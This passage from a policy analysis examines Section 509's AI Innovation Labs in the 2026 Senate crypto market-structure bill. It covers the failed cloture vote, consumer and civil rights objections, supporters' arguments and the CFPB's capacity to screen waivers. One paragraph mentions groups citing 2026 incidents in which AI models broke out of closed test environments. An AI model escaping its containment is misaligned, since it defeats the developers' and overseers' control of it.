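| 14 May 2026 | Senate Banking Committee adopts Rounds's amendment | 15–9 | This vote added them |
| 14 May 2026 | Senate Banking Committee approves the bill | 15–9 | Yes |
| 15 September 2026 | Senate votes on cloture on the motion to proceed | 49–50, with 60 needed | Yes |

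The House passed its bill by a large majority, but that bill did not include the labs, so the vote does not measure support for them. If the Senate had passed its own version, the House would have had to vote again before the labs could become law.

At least one law firm's note reverses the September figures, giving 50 votes in favour and 49 against. The party numbers support 49 in favour and 50 against, since Republicans held 53 seats and four of them voted no. The simplest reading is that the other 49 Republicans cast all the votes to proceed.

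### Why the September vote failed

The sponsors could not reach 60 votes without Democrats, and they had spent months trying to win some over. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, a lead sponsor, said in her statement on the 10 September text that it included more than 114 provisions Democrats had requested. But Politico reported that no Democrat supported it, according to The Block.

The main unresolved dispute was over President Trump's crypto businesses. He had made hundreds of millions of dollars from World Liberty Financial, a crypto company linked to his family, and from a token that bears his name. In July he agreed to a rule that would bar public officials, government employees and their spouses from issuing or sponsoring digital assets. The Justice Department would enforce the rule, which would expire in January 2029, when his term ends.

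Democrats considered this inadequate. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to act against the president's businesses, and state attorneys general would have no power to step in. Tillis joined Democrats in proposing different language, but the September text kept the Justice Department in charge.

Stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold a constant value, usually one dollar, caused another long dispute. Crypto companies wanted to pay rewards to customers who held stablecoins, and banks feared that customers would move their deposits to collect them. The bill moved toward the banks' position between January and May, when the title of Section 404 changed from "Preserving rewards for stablecoin holders" to "Prohibiting interest and yield on payment stablecoins". The May version bans payments that work like interest on a bank deposit but still allows rewards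 for using the coins, for instance to make a purchase.

The Block's account of the bill's setbacks before the vote lists these two disputes and a third over money laundering and other illicit finance. It does not mention the AI labs. Fortune's account of the obstacles in May does not mention them either, but the labs had not yet been added to the bill when Fortune published it.

The four Republican no votes are also weak evidence of how those senators view the AI labs. After the vote failed, Tillis moved to reconsider it. Senate rules allow that motion only from a senator who voted on the winning side or did not vote, so a senator who wants a second attempt will sometimes vote no on purpose. The motion lets the Senate return to the same cloture vote without filing for cloture again, though cloture would still need 60 votes. Tillis's objections to the bill were about ethics, and he had sponsored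 the AI labs in 2025.

The AI provision is very unlikely to have changed the result. The sponsors fell 11 votes short, and removing the labs from the bill would not have settled the dispute over the president's businesses. Kim and Heinrich, two of the Democrats whose votes the sponsors might have sought, had sponsored almost the same provision a year earlier. The letters from the ACLU and others may have added to the several reasons some Democrats already had to vote no.

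The Senate held the bill back, as the ACLU had asked, but mainly for reasons other than Section 509, so the failed vote was not a victory for the ACLU on the merits of that section. A deal on ethics could have revived the bill with the AI labs still in it.

### Prospects in December 2026

By early December there had been no such deal, and the sponsors had low expectations for the last weeks of the session. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both it and Tillis's motion will lapse. The House would also need time to consider whatever the Senate passed, which makes late passage even harder.

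When Senator Lummis's office announced the merged bill in July in *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026), she called the following weeks "likely the last real chance we will have for years". She did not seek re-election and leaves the Senate in January. Tillis, one of the AI labs' Republican sponsors, who had also tried to broker the ethics rule, leaves at the same time.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and have talked about writing a new version of the crypto bill in 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who is expected to chair the Banking Committee, called the Clarity Act "a bill written by the crypto industry for the crypto industry" at the May meeting. As chair, she would largely decide which bills the committee considers and what the first draft contains. She would probably leave out a provision that consumer and civil rights groups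 have campaigned against.

Rounds or another supporter could offer the labs as an amendment again. If the party numbers on the committee reversed, to 13 Democrats and 11 Republicans, united Republicans would need two Democrats for a majority, the same number who appear to have supported the amendment in May. But some Democrats may have paid it little attention then, and a second vote would follow a campaign by dozens of groups that many Democrats regard as allies.

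The provision could also return outside the crypto bill. The SANDBOX Act and the 2025 House and Senate bills on AI labs lapse in January, but members can reintroduce them. Kim and Heinrich have Senate terms until January 2031, so the labs could again have sponsors from both parties. Adding the labs to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass, such as the yearly defence or spending bills, would be quicker, and would leave senators with the same all-or-nothing choice they faced in September.

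## The case for striking the provision

Consumer groups opposed the AI labs before the labs were part of a crypto bill. In December 2025, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) publicised a joint letter against the stand-alone bill. In the Center's press release, Patrick Woodall of Americans for Financial Reform, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned that banks might trust AI systems that understate their risks, much as the industry had misjudged subprime mortgages before the financial crisis. On 12 May 2026, two days before the Senate Banking Committee adopted the labs, Woodall's organisation and 89 others wrote to Congress against the same idea, according to its press release, *AFR Joined by 89 Groups to Oppose Financial AI Sandbox Giveaway* (2026).

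Despite both letters, the House Financial Services Committee approved an amended version of the House bill on 24 June, according to Woodall's *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026), a critique of the House and Senate texts. A committee in each chamber has now approved the labs as a separate measure.

### Who objects, and to what

The ACLU first argues that the provision is unnecessary because AI is already growing fast without it. It also separates research from experiments on the public, and that distinction is sound. A bank can build a lending model, run it on ten years of old loan files and compare its choices with what the borrowers did, all without a waiver, because none of this decides anyone's application. Most of the rules in dispute start to matter when the bank uses the model to turn down a real applicant, so a waiver mostly helps a firm at the stage where the public carries the risk.

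The bank that wanted to replace the specific reasons required by Regulation B with an online tool could try the tool without a waiver by sending applicants both. Only a bank that can't produce the reasons, or doesn't want to, needs a waiver, and the statute would still require the reasons. The ACLU's argument is weaker where a regulation prescribes a method that the AI would replace. A lender that must run the old method alongside the new one can compare the results, but it has to pay for both and may decide not to try the AI.

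The ACLU also objects to the timing, since AI leaders are themselves warning of catastrophic risks and asking Congress to regulate. This is a fair complaint about Congress's priorities, but it has little to do with Section 509, which would probably attract credit models and customer service software rather than the systems those leaders have in mind.

The joint letter about the September vote, signed by the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI Now Institute and several other groups, focuses more on what customers could lose. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists privacy, financial security and access to important financial opportunities. The sponsors also use the word "access", since a project can meet the first standard for approval by improving it. They mean that more people would get credit, while the letter's signatories fear that AI would shut some people out.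 Both could happen if a model approved more applicants overall but wrongly refused a smaller group.

The nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups that wrote on 14 September focus on fair lending. They worry about models that treat applicants differently because of race, and about models that look neutral but unjustifiably harm one group. They describe four abuses they believe the section would legalise, including the unlawful refusal of Black mortgage applicants. Whether it would do so depends on how far waiving a regulation can weaken the statute behind it.

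The nine groups also cite incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke out of the closed environments where developers were testing them. These incidents have little bearing on most lending software, because a credit model takes in facts about an applicant, returns a score, and cannot do anything else. They are more relevant to AI agents, which Section 509 also covers, because agents can log in to other systems and move money. A bank that let an agent into customers' accounts would need strong security rules, and the section would let the bank ask to have them waived.

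Six of those nine groups had already signed Americans for Financial Reform's July letter from 78 organisations, which has a wider range of signatories and makes a broader argument. The signatories include labour unions, Consumer Reports, investor groups and 31 state or local organisations, many of which give free legal help. Another signatory, the federal credit union Brooklyn Cooperative, could itself apply for a waiver.

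The 78 organisations concede that AI could cut costs, catch fraud and widen access to financial services, but they want existing law to keep applying. They see no need for exemptions because financial firms already use AI under that law for customer service, loan decisions, trading and risk management. This is good evidence that the rules allow many uses of AI, but it can't show that they never block a useful product, because a blocked product would not be on the market.

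Borrowers and state officials could still sue under any law that lets them, because the limits on enforcement bind only the six agencies. The letter's claim that people harmed by a waiver would have "little to no path for redress" is therefore overstated.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), which had signed the July letter, sent its own letter on 4 August, but much of its criticism does not apply to the labs. It objects that small firms could escape consumer law just by calling their technology innovative, and that they would have a reason to stay small. The bill's size limits apply to the CFTC-SEC Micro-Innovation Sandbox, not to Section 509, which is open to the largest banks. The federation also calls the provision another attempt to override state AI laws, but Section 509 contains nothing about state law.

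Woodall makes a better argument about incentives. Under the bill, a firm qualifies for relief by using AI, whether or not AI is the reason the rule fits badly. A lender could apply if software made its loan decisions, but not if its staff made the same decisions by hand. The bill defines AI so broadly that firms could also seek waivers for scoring models that comply with the rules today. The best reply is that the bill requires the alternative to be "essential". That is hard to argue when the model already satisfies the rule, though a lenient agency might not insist on it.

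Woodall and the 78 organisations are also concerned about financial stability. If many banks rely on the same few AI suppliers, their models may make similar lending and trading decisions at the same time, which could inflate a bubble and then worsen the crash. Section 509 handles this poorly because each applicant has to address only the systemic risk from its own project. Fifty banks could each truthfully say that their project posed no threat, even if the projects together did. An agency could count how many banks already use a model and limit the next project's scope, but it would have to do so on its own initiative. The opponents' warnings about stockbrokers and investors matter less for Section 509, since the SEC would have no lab.

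### Discretion and favouritism

Two complaints about the agencies' power seem to contradict each other. The nine groups say agency heads would have too much discretion, and some might use it to enforce the rules only against firms they dislike. Woodall says the agencies would have to approve almost everything.

Both are partly right, because the provision gives an agency head more freedom to approve a project than to refuse it. The agency head may approve a project without setting conditions or explaining why, but to refuse one, must identify a standard that the applicant has failed to meet and give reasons in writing.

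The opponents' best answer from the text is the rulemaking requirement. Under the U.S. Senate's July text, each agency must open its rules for the lab to public comment for 60 days. An agency could use those rules to commit itself to standard conditions for every project, such as audits or a cap on customers. A later agency head who wanted looser terms would have to go through the same process to change them. But nothing requires an agency to include such conditions, and one that wanted more discretion could write rules with few commitments.

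The nine groups therefore fear that the agency would show favouritism by granting waivers to firms with friends there. A waiver can be worth a lot of money, because an online lender exempt from a costly rule could undercut competitors that still had to follow it.

The main protection against unequal treatment is the duty to approve, which other opponents attack as a rubber stamp. A rival that submitted the same plan as the first lender could insist on the same treatment. If the agency refused, the rival could take the agency's written reasons to court, and courts can overturn a decision that treats like cases differently without a good explanation. But the rival would need to know what the first lender got, and the agency would not have to tell anyone.

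### Approval by default

In Americans for Financial Reform's *Nearly 80 Civil Rights, Labor, Consumer, Tech Accountability Groups Oppose AI Sandbox* (2026), Woodall said the provision would "rubber-stamp AI-driven discrimination". The phrase fits the automatic approvals best, because they can happen without any official having formed a view of the project.

An agency with doubts could avoid this outcome quite easily by refusing before the deadline, explaining what was missing and inviting the firm to amend its application. The default therefore matters mainly when an agency has too many applications to read, or when its leaders would rather let a project through by default than approve it themselves.

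Woodall also complains that firms need not tell the agency what data a model uses or how the model weighs it. The application must include "a description of the AI test project", which could be a single sentence. But each agency designs its own application form and can ask for more information before the deadline, which is a good answer to this complaint. A competent agency would ask for the data and the test results. It would have a weaker case for refusing a firm only because it left those questions blank, since the text requires approval once the firm has met the listed requirements.

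A single decision at the start is also poorly suited to models that drift, because a project that met the standards when it was approved might no longer meet them a year later. The text requires each agency to write procedures for modifying approved projects. Those procedures could let an agency tighten a project's terms if its model drifted, but the text doesn't specify whether the agency could do so against the firm's wishes.

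The power to ask a court to halt a project is a weak safeguard, partly because the wording is new. Woodall notes that "immediate danger to consumers or investors" appears in no other federal law on finance, consumer protection or civil rights, so judges would have no settled meaning to apply. The power to sue over risks to financial markets is also hard to reconcile with the approval standard. If an agency approved a trading model despite a 40% chance of systemic risk and later sued over that risk, the bank would answer that the agency knew about it when it approved the model. The agency would have a much stronger case with new evidence.

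The House committee's version addresses a few of these gaps. According to Woodall, it would have firms describe their risk assessments, testing and monitoring where applicable, and would let agencies write privacy rules where appropriate. It would also preserve the agencies' power to order a firm to stop a project without first going to court, but only if the project was causing "unmitigable or irreparable harm". Woodall dismisses this power as too late to help anyone, which seems right for a borrower who has already lost a house, but a regulator's order is still faster than a lawsuit. The Senate's merged text, released four weeks after the House committee's vote, included none of these changes.

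### Secret participants and uninformed customers

Critics object to the ban on naming firms in the reports to Congress because outsiders often find discrimination before regulators do. Federal law requires most mortgage lenders to disclose data on their applications, including applicants' race. A researcher who knew that a lender had received a waiver in March could check whether it refused more Black applicants afterwards. Without the name and the date, the researcher would not know which lender or period to examine. Discrimination in car loans would be even harder to find because there is no comparable public data.

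Woodall points out that the public can comment on many bank applications, including those for new charters, mergers and branch closures, and that many regulators publish requests for no-action letters. Section 509 gives the public a say on each lab's general rules but not on any application.

The best reply is that an agency could still publish its approvals outside the reports, and could promise in its rules to do so. Firms could reasonably ask to keep some details private, such as how a model works, but that doesn't justify hiding the firm's name or the rule it no longer has to follow. The CFTC-SEC sandbox would withhold only the confidential parts.

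The objection about consent is harder to assess. The ACLU compares customers to guinea pigs, borrowing from medicine, where patients normally agree to join a trial. Woodall adds that customers would have no right to opt out.

But federal law does not generally give borrowers that choice now. A bank can switch to a new credit model without asking its applicants. Section 509 would also let the bank drop a protection those applicants would otherwise have had. Applicants who might lose a protection have a much stronger claim to know about the change.

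An agency could make notice a condition of approval. A lender would spend very little to add a line to the application form saying that the loan is part of a federal test, which rule has been waived, and where to complain. A right to opt out would cost more, because the lender would have to keep its old process running for applicants who opted out, but those applicants would also give the agency a comparison group.

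Congress could fix most of these defects with a page or two of changes, but the opponents mostly asked it to drop the labs. The 78 organisations urged members to oppose any bill that contained the language. One reason is that better drafting would not address the ACLU's point that firms don't need waivers to do research. Another is distrust of the agencies, since nearly every reply above relies on an agency doing more than the text requires.

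### Whether the CFPB could screen applications

The CFPB would matter most to borrowers because both banks and online lenders would need its approval for relief from rules such as Regulation B. It has also had a turbulent two years.

The bureau has lost nearly 30% of its staff since September 2024, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). The following month a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

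The enforcement figures have fallen further than the headcount. National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) gives these totals for the year from July 2025 to June 2026:

| CFPB enforcement | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public enforcement actions started | 1 |
| Actions resolved, including the one above | 9 |
| Actions the bureau dismissed or left as plaintiff | 1 |
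| Actions still in court at the end of June 2026 | 5 |
| Final orders against firms ended early | 16 |
| Share of pending investigations closed | About 40% |

Some of this is less dramatic than it looks, because in most of the 16 cases the firm had already paid its penalties and compensated its customers. The bureau's leaders defend the decline as a choice to pursue real losses and identifiable victims. But they now apply the same test to fair lending, where they look for intentional discrimination. That test is poorly suited to AI models, which can do a lot of harm to one group without anyone intending it.

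Supervision, in which examiners check a firm before anyone has sued it, also shrank. In February 2025, stop-work orders paused 274 examinations and 189 monitoring exercises, according to the inspector general's findings in National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*. Some of that work resumed from March. In April, the bureau's chief legal officer called for halving the number of these checks, with 70% of the remaining effort going to banks and other deposit-takers and 30% to other firms, the group that the CFPB's own lab would mostly serve.

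Customer complaints can also reveal a bad project, but they were backlogged too. In June 2026, about 17,100 complaints were waiting for staff to route them by hand, and about 3,800 of those had waited more than 30 days. A complaint from a borrower harmed by a waiver might sit in that queue for weeks before anyone connected it to a test.

The bureau's data security is a smaller concern, mainly for applicants, who would give it detailed business plans. According to FedScoop, the inspector general rated the bureau's security programme at level 2 out of five and found that a single employee managed its data inventory. The bureau's chief information officer replied that the bureau had had no major security incident in fiscal 2026 and had cut its vulnerabilities by 55%.

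The CFPB might still be able to review the applications. The inspector general found that the staff cuts themselves had limited effect on operations, because courts had intervened. With 70% of its former staff, the agency could probably review a few dozen proposals a year, and it may have lawyers available because it started only one public case in twelve months. Several hundred proposals at once would be much harder to handle, especially as the bill provides no money for the labs.

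The better reason for doubt is that the bureau's leaders have chosen to do less with the staff they have, cutting back examinations and closing investigations. Section 509 would rely on them to look hard for reasons to refuse a waiver and then monitor the firms that received one. They might do this well, but the text would allow them to do very little, and opponents can point to their recent record as evidence that they would prefer to do little.

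The evidence has limits. Even if the bill had passed in September 2026, no firm could have applied before autumn 2027, when the CFPB might have had a different director and a larger or much smaller staff. The other five agencies might also be more careful, though that would not help the customers of an online lender overseen only by the CFPB.

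## The case for AI Innovation Labs

Supporters of Section 509 worry that regulators and banks are too cautious to use AI, while opponents worry that regulators would do too little to supervise it. In March 2026 the Treasury launched a review of how federal rules affect AI in finance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said regulators should recognise "failure to adopt productivity-enhancing technology as its own risk", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC, Treasury Department launch effort to support financial sector AI adoption* (2026). If a bank keeps a weak fraud filter because its lawyers are nervous about a better one, its customers lose money the better filter would have saved.

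### Who supports the labs

Most of the arguments for the labs come from the campaign for the earlier stand-alone bills. Those bills are similar enough to Section 509 that the arguments mostly apply to it too, except where they concern the SEC. When the merged text of the crypto bill came out in July 2026, Senators Lummis, Scott and John Boozman of Arkansas praised what it would do for digital assets, consumers and national security, but they did not mention AI in their statements, which appear in Markets Media's *Updated Text for Digital Asset Market Clarity Act Released* (2026).

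The American Fintech Council (2025), a trade group for financial technology companies and banks, endorsed the stand-alone bill two weeks after Rounds reintroduced it. The Innovative Payments Association, another trade group, added its support in April with *The IPA Supports H.R. 4801* (2026). The American Fintech Council (2026) backed the bill again in May on behalf of more than 150 companies and partners. These groups' members have an obvious interest in waivers, but they are also well placed to know where the rules get in their way.

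Credit unions were more guarded at first. CU Times (2025) reported that in September 2025 their main trade group told Congress that "guardrails are needed" so that consumer protection keeps pace with AI. By May 2026 the group supported the House bill. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 33 votes to 19 on 13 May, according to America's Credit Unions' *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee* (2026). The Senate committee adopted the labs the next day. Woodall's date of 24 June may be when the House committee formally reported the bill.

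ACA International (2026), which represents debt collectors, called the committee's support strong and bipartisan. That is generous, since the committee passed three other bills backed by credit unions at the same meeting with only one no vote in total.

### What supporters expect the labs to achieve

Rounds said in July 2025 that the labs would let firms experiment "without applying outdated rules that don't fit today's technology", according to MeriTalk's *AI Sandbox Bill Touches Back Down in House, Senate*. Home appraisals are a good example, though not his. Federal bank regulators require a licensed or certified appraiser to value the property behind many larger mortgages. A bank whose AI model valued homes more accurately than an appraiser would still need one, usually at the borrower's expense. Under a waiver, the bank could rely on the model for a few hundred homes and send appraisers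 to a sample of them as a check. The trial would need that check because Common Cause and others describe automated valuation models as a documented source of racial bias.

Firms also hold back from using a new AI tool when they can't tell how a regulator would apply the rules to it. JD Supra's legal commentary *AI Innovation Act Would Bring New Era to Financial Services Industry* suggests that labs would let firms try AI in areas such as credit scoring and fraud detection without the immediate risk of penalties. Banks do seem to hesitate for this reason, because a compliance officer who approves a new model gets little credit if it works and much of the blame if the bank is fined.

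A lender building a model that will run for years has to consider how the CFPB's next director might enforce the rules, even though the bureau started only one public case in the year to June 2026. Unlike informal leniency, a waiver would restrict enforcement of the named regulation until the project's end date, whoever ran the agency.

The American Fintech Council goes further and says the bill would provide clear "rules of the road" for AI. That claim is harder to support, because the bill contains no rules on how to use AI and each waiver would set terms for only one project. If the agency kept the terms confidential, other firms would learn nothing from them. The council also expects less regulatory fragmentation, although six agencies would each write rules for their own labs.

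Supporters' better argument is that regulators could learn from the trials. An agency that followed a trial from the start could see a model's errors as they happened, instead of reconstructing them from complaints two years later. Regulators need the practice. In February 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, whether banks and brokers had adequate guardrails for AI agents. Atkins replied that "people are still experimenting" and that it was probably too early to tell, according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*.

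Section 509 lets each agency decide what data a firm must hand over during its project, so how much an agency learned would depend on what it asked for. ACA International lists companies' reports to their regulators among the House bill's key provisions. The House Financial Services Committee seems to have recognized some of the difficulty. Its staff memo for a December 2025 hearing, *From Principles to Policy* (2025), lists a draft bill for a study of data sharing in AI sandboxes and another that would make regulators assess the risks of their own "outdated supervisory technologies". An agency with poor tools would learn less from observing a firm's tools.

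The labs' main appeal to small banks and credit unions is a formal application process with a deadline. A large bank has lawyers who talk to its examiners all year, while a credit union with 40 employees may not know whom to ask. Applying would still be a burden because it requires a detailed business plan and an estimate of economic impact. But firms under the same agency could apply together, so thirty credit unions buying the same fraud detection software could share one application. This would help them if the NCUA made joint applications easy.

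The sponsors' international argument is mostly about competition. In the House Financial Services Committee's announcement, Representative Hill said the bill was "key to keeping the U.S. at the forefront" of AI in finance, and Representative Steil spoke of winning the "tech race". Neither named a foreign programme, but Britain's financial regulator has run a sandbox since 2016, and several other countries have followed. American firms can fairly complain that competitors abroad have an option they lack, though the existence of these programmes doesn't show that they produced better products.

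### Why supporters prefer approval one project at a time

Rounds described the labs as "a controlled environment", and Representative Torres said the bill would make sure "innovation and oversight go hand in hand". The safeguards they have in mind are the application standards, the conditions an agency can attach, the end date and the power to ask a court to stop a dangerous project.

These safeguards look better when compared with general deregulation than with the existing rules. For a regulator who is unsure about a rule, a waiver is clearly a better test than repeal. Suppose the CFPB thought that Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons was holding back good lending models. If it repealed the requirement, every lender could stop following it at once, and the bureau would have no borrowers still covered by it for comparison. A waiver for one bank and 50,000 applicants would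 put fewer people at risk. The bureau could compare those applicants' results with those of other banks' customers, then let the waiver expire if the applicants' results were bad.

The advantage shrinks as agencies grant more waivers, because an agency could approve each one without the public comment that a repeal usually requires. The labs also would not replace general deregulation. The Treasury is already reviewing the rules for everyone, so firms could end up with both waivers and looser rules.

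Some supporters describe a stricter programme than the one in the bill. Rounds asked Bessent about a "time-limited AI sandbox", which Bessent called a "very interesting option", according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking*. Atkins told Rounds that he agreed with the bill's premise but had not read it. He wanted an SEC exemption that was "cabined, time-limited, transparent, flexible" and focused on protecting investors. Section 509 has no maximum duration and does not require an agency to tell the public about individual projects.

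Atkins's agency, the SEC, later created an exemption closer to his description. It took effect on 17 September 2026, two days after the Senate vote failed, and covers certain trading in shares in the form of crypto tokens for five years. According to Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking*, a trading venue must give detailed public notice at least 30 days before it opens and agree to SEC examinations. Trading in the lower of two tiers may cover no more than 75 stocks and 0.25% of average daily share volume.

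The SEC's exemption has nothing to do with AI, but it weakens the case for leaving such limits out of Section 509. The SEC wanted to encourage innovation and still chose a cap, an end date and public notice. It also acted without the Clarity Act. However, the SEC has unusually broad power to exempt firms from securities law, and a bank regulator may not have the same freedom with every rule it enforces. This is a reasonable argument for giving the six agencies some waiver power by statute.

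### Which rules stand in the way

The claim that firms need waivers would be stronger if supporters said which regulations they want waived. They had several opportunities to do so but gave almost no examples.

| Date | Occasion | Regulation named as a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Rounds reintroduces his bill | A proposed SEC rule |
| August 2025 | American Fintech Council announces its support | None |
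| December 2025 | House Financial Services Committee staff prepare members for a hearing on the bill | None |
| February 2026 | Rounds asks Bessent for the "biggest impediments" to AI in banks | None in the reported answer |
| April 2026 | Innovative Payments Association writes in support | None |

Rounds's example is weak support for Section 509, because the SEC never adopted the rule he cited and would not have a lab under that section. The proposed rule would have made brokers and investment advisers remove conflicts of interest that arose from their use of predictive software, for instance if an app steered customers towards trades that earned the firm more. Rounds said the rule would have raised costs and shut out smaller firms.

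Bessent told Rounds that there was still "a great amount of learning to do" and that regulators were working with private firms to bring in AI gradually. The Treasury was still looking for barriers to AI. In December 2025 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, had recommended that agencies identify "regulatory impediments" to AI, according to FedScoop. In March the council and the Treasury announced four roundtables with banks, technology firms and regulators to discuss the most valuable uses of AI and how to expand them. Rounds had introduced his first bill nineteen months earlier. Congress would have done better to wait for the results of the roundtables before deciding that firms needed waivers from any regulation they chose.

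The December 2025 House hearing was another chance to ask banks and credit unions which of their regulators' rules had stopped a project, but none testified. The witnesses came from Google Cloud, Nasdaq, Zillow, the cybersecurity firm Palo Alto Networks and the consumer group Public Citizen.

Supporters' own accounts suggest that rules have done little to hold back fraud detection. The Innovative Payments Association says the industry has "safely used" AI for several years in areas such as fraud prevention. Daniel Gorfine, a consultant, told a House hearing in September 2025 that financial firms had used advanced analytics since the 1980s and applied them to fraud detection in the 1990s, according to PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking’s AI Promise and Pitfalls*. PYMNTS's *Capitol Hill Confronts AI’s Growing Grip on Financial Services* reported that three months later, witnesses who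 disagreed on policy broadly agreed that AI was already changing fraud detection and risk scoring. This history supports the ACLU's view that AI can spread in finance without waivers, but it doesn't settle whether the rules suit new AI agents, which are very different from old fraud filters.

The evidence on customer service is even weaker. When Hill asked Bessent how AI could improve customer service in the financial industry, Bessent cited the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, which hoped to cut waiting times. A bank can already put a chatbot on its website if it follows the same rules on disclosures and complaints as it would with human staff. It is hard to see why using software would make those rules impossible to follow.

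Supporters could make their best case in lending, because Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, and this is an obstacle for some models. Whether a waiver is a good idea depends on how well borrowers fare when lenders use those models.

Another likely obstacle may lie outside Section 509. Dynamo AI, which sells guardrails for AI systems, asked Congress for sandboxes and for discussions on the future of "model risk management", the work a bank does to test and document its models so that it doesn't rely on a faulty one. Regulators have set their expectations for this work largely through guidance. They wrote those expectations with simpler statistics in mind, so banks may struggle to meet them with complex AI models. But guidance is not a regulation, so a waiver would not clearly cover it, and the agencies can rewrite it without an act of Congress.

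Supporters can fairly reply that a bank has little reason to announce which rule it would like to escape, since its examiners and critics would notice. Uncertainty is also hard to attribute to one regulation. And because each application must name the regulation at issue, the labs would produce a list of barriers, probably a more honest one than a public hearing would. This is a decent argument for a small trial programme but a weak one for a permanent programme open to every firm the six agencies regulate.

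### Labs with firmer limits

Consumer Reports (2025), the product-testing and consumer advocacy organisation, took a position between the two sides. It opposed the stand-alone bill as introduced in a December 2025 letter to the leaders of the House committee, but described a sandbox it could accept.

That sandbox would cover genuinely new uses of AI where the current rules are unclear. It would not help firms that merely find the rules burdensome. Participating firms would face closer scrutiny and in return would get a safe harbour, which would protect them from penalties if they tried in good faith to comply. No firm could obtain a waiver of the rules on discrimination, privacy, safety, fraud or deception.

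The bank that wanted to replace Regulation B's specific reasons with an online tool would get nothing from such a sandbox, because it understands the rule and wants to stop following it. Another bank might have a model that produces reasons but be unsure whether they are specific enough. It could qualify. It would keep sending applicants the reasons, and the regulator would not fine it if they later turned out to be too vague. This addresses the fear of enforcement, the supporters' most persuasive complaint, without changing credit applicants' rights.

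Consumer Reports also wanted firms to test their systems for bias or submit them to formal audits. Some of its other criticisms are less convincing when applied to Section 509. It objected that firms would only have to "explain" a project's benefits, while an earlier version required firms to "demonstrate" them. The application does ask for an explanation, but the agency doesn't have to approve the project unless the firm shows that the project probably meets the standards.

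The letter contains no request for Congress to publish participants' names or cap the size of projects. But the Clarity Act's sponsors included both measures in the CFTC-SEC sandbox, and Atkins called for transparency and clear boundaries in his own exemption. Common Cause and others object to the secrecy of the reports to Congress, but they reject Section 509 outright, so they cannot be counted as supporters of a compromise.

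The case for compensation is the least developed. Consumer Reports complained that the bill gave consumers no clear way to seek redress when AI harmed them, but it did not propose a compensation scheme. One option would be to require each firm, as a condition of approval, to repay losses that the waived rule would have prevented. That would work for an overcharge, which the firm can calculate, but it would be much harder for a refused mortgage, because nobody can be sure what the applicant would have gained from the house.

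Consumer Reports later signed the July 2026 letter urging members of Congress to oppose any bill that contained the AI labs. This was consistent with its earlier position, since Section 509 still allowed the waivers it had objected to. The sponsors also lost a group that might have helped them write a version with broader support.

Supporters could accept most of these limits without giving up much. A size cap, for example, fits their description of the labs as a place for tests. They would find it much harder to accept putting anti-discrimination rules off limits, because those rules include Regulation B, the one AI lenders have the clearest reason to want changed. Even if the labs couldn't touch Regulation B, they would have plenty to test, including home valuations and AI agents that pay bills.

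## Whether privacy and civil rights protections could be waived

Section 509 would let a regulator waive some privacy and civil rights rules, but the statutes that those rules implement would stay in force. Customers could therefore lose more protection in areas where Congress had left more of it to the regulator. The ban on discrimination in lending is in statutes, but most of the detailed data security requirements are in regulations.

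### The ACLU's claims about the text

The ACLU said companies could seek waivers from "*any* regulation from a financial regulator". This is true of the six agencies that would have labs, because the U.S. Senate's July text exempts none of their rules from waiver. But the statement is too broad, because no lab could waive a rule that belonged only to the SEC, the CFTC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many lenders that are not banks.

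The ACLU was also right that firms could seek waivers of privacy and civil rights rules. A project would have to be consistent with the purposes of the money-laundering laws, but the text has no matching condition for fair lending or privacy law. The CFPB's existing power to make exceptions is narrower. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from April, quotes the provision that lets the bureau's regulations make exceptions for "any class of transactions". Those exceptions must serve the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's purposes, prevent evasion or make compliance easier. Section 509 would let the bureau make an exception for a single lender without meeting any of these tests.

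The release's subheading names "AI companies" as the applicants. Some of them could apply themselves, but not developers that only sell their models to banks. Consumer finance law generally treats analysing people's credit histories for lending decisions as a financial service, so a company that sells AI credit scores could probably apply to the CFPB. A company whose AI agent moves customers' money probably could too.

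The ACLU's weakest claim is that all this would happen "without oversight". A waiver would limit how agencies enforce one named regulation. It would not stop examiners from visiting a bank or reading its files, because those powers come from laws that Section 509 does not change. Woodall argues that a firm could propose, and an agency could accept, a compliance strategy that excluded supervision. The text does not authorize a strategy to do that, but it also does not require an agency to examine the firm.

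Woodall also writes that regulators could not enforce federal *statutes* against a test project except as the firm's strategy allowed. But the Senate provision cited for this restricts only enforcement of "a regulation". The claim may fit the original House bill better, if that bill let firms name statutes in their applications.

### Five statutes and their regulations

The table separates what Congress required from what regulators added.

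| Statute | What the statute itself requires | What regulations add | Who issued the main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No discrimination in credit; specific reasons for a refusal | A low score is not a sufficient reason; record-keeping; limits on what lenders may ask | CFPB (Regulation B) |
| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Public data on mortgage applications, grouped by race, sex, age, income and area | Ethnicity; the contents of loan-by-loan records; how to ask applicants | CFPB (Regulation C) |
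| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Notice when a credit report counts against an applicant; a right to dispute errors | Detail on notices and accuracy; safe disposal of records | CFPB (Regulation V); several agencies for disposal |
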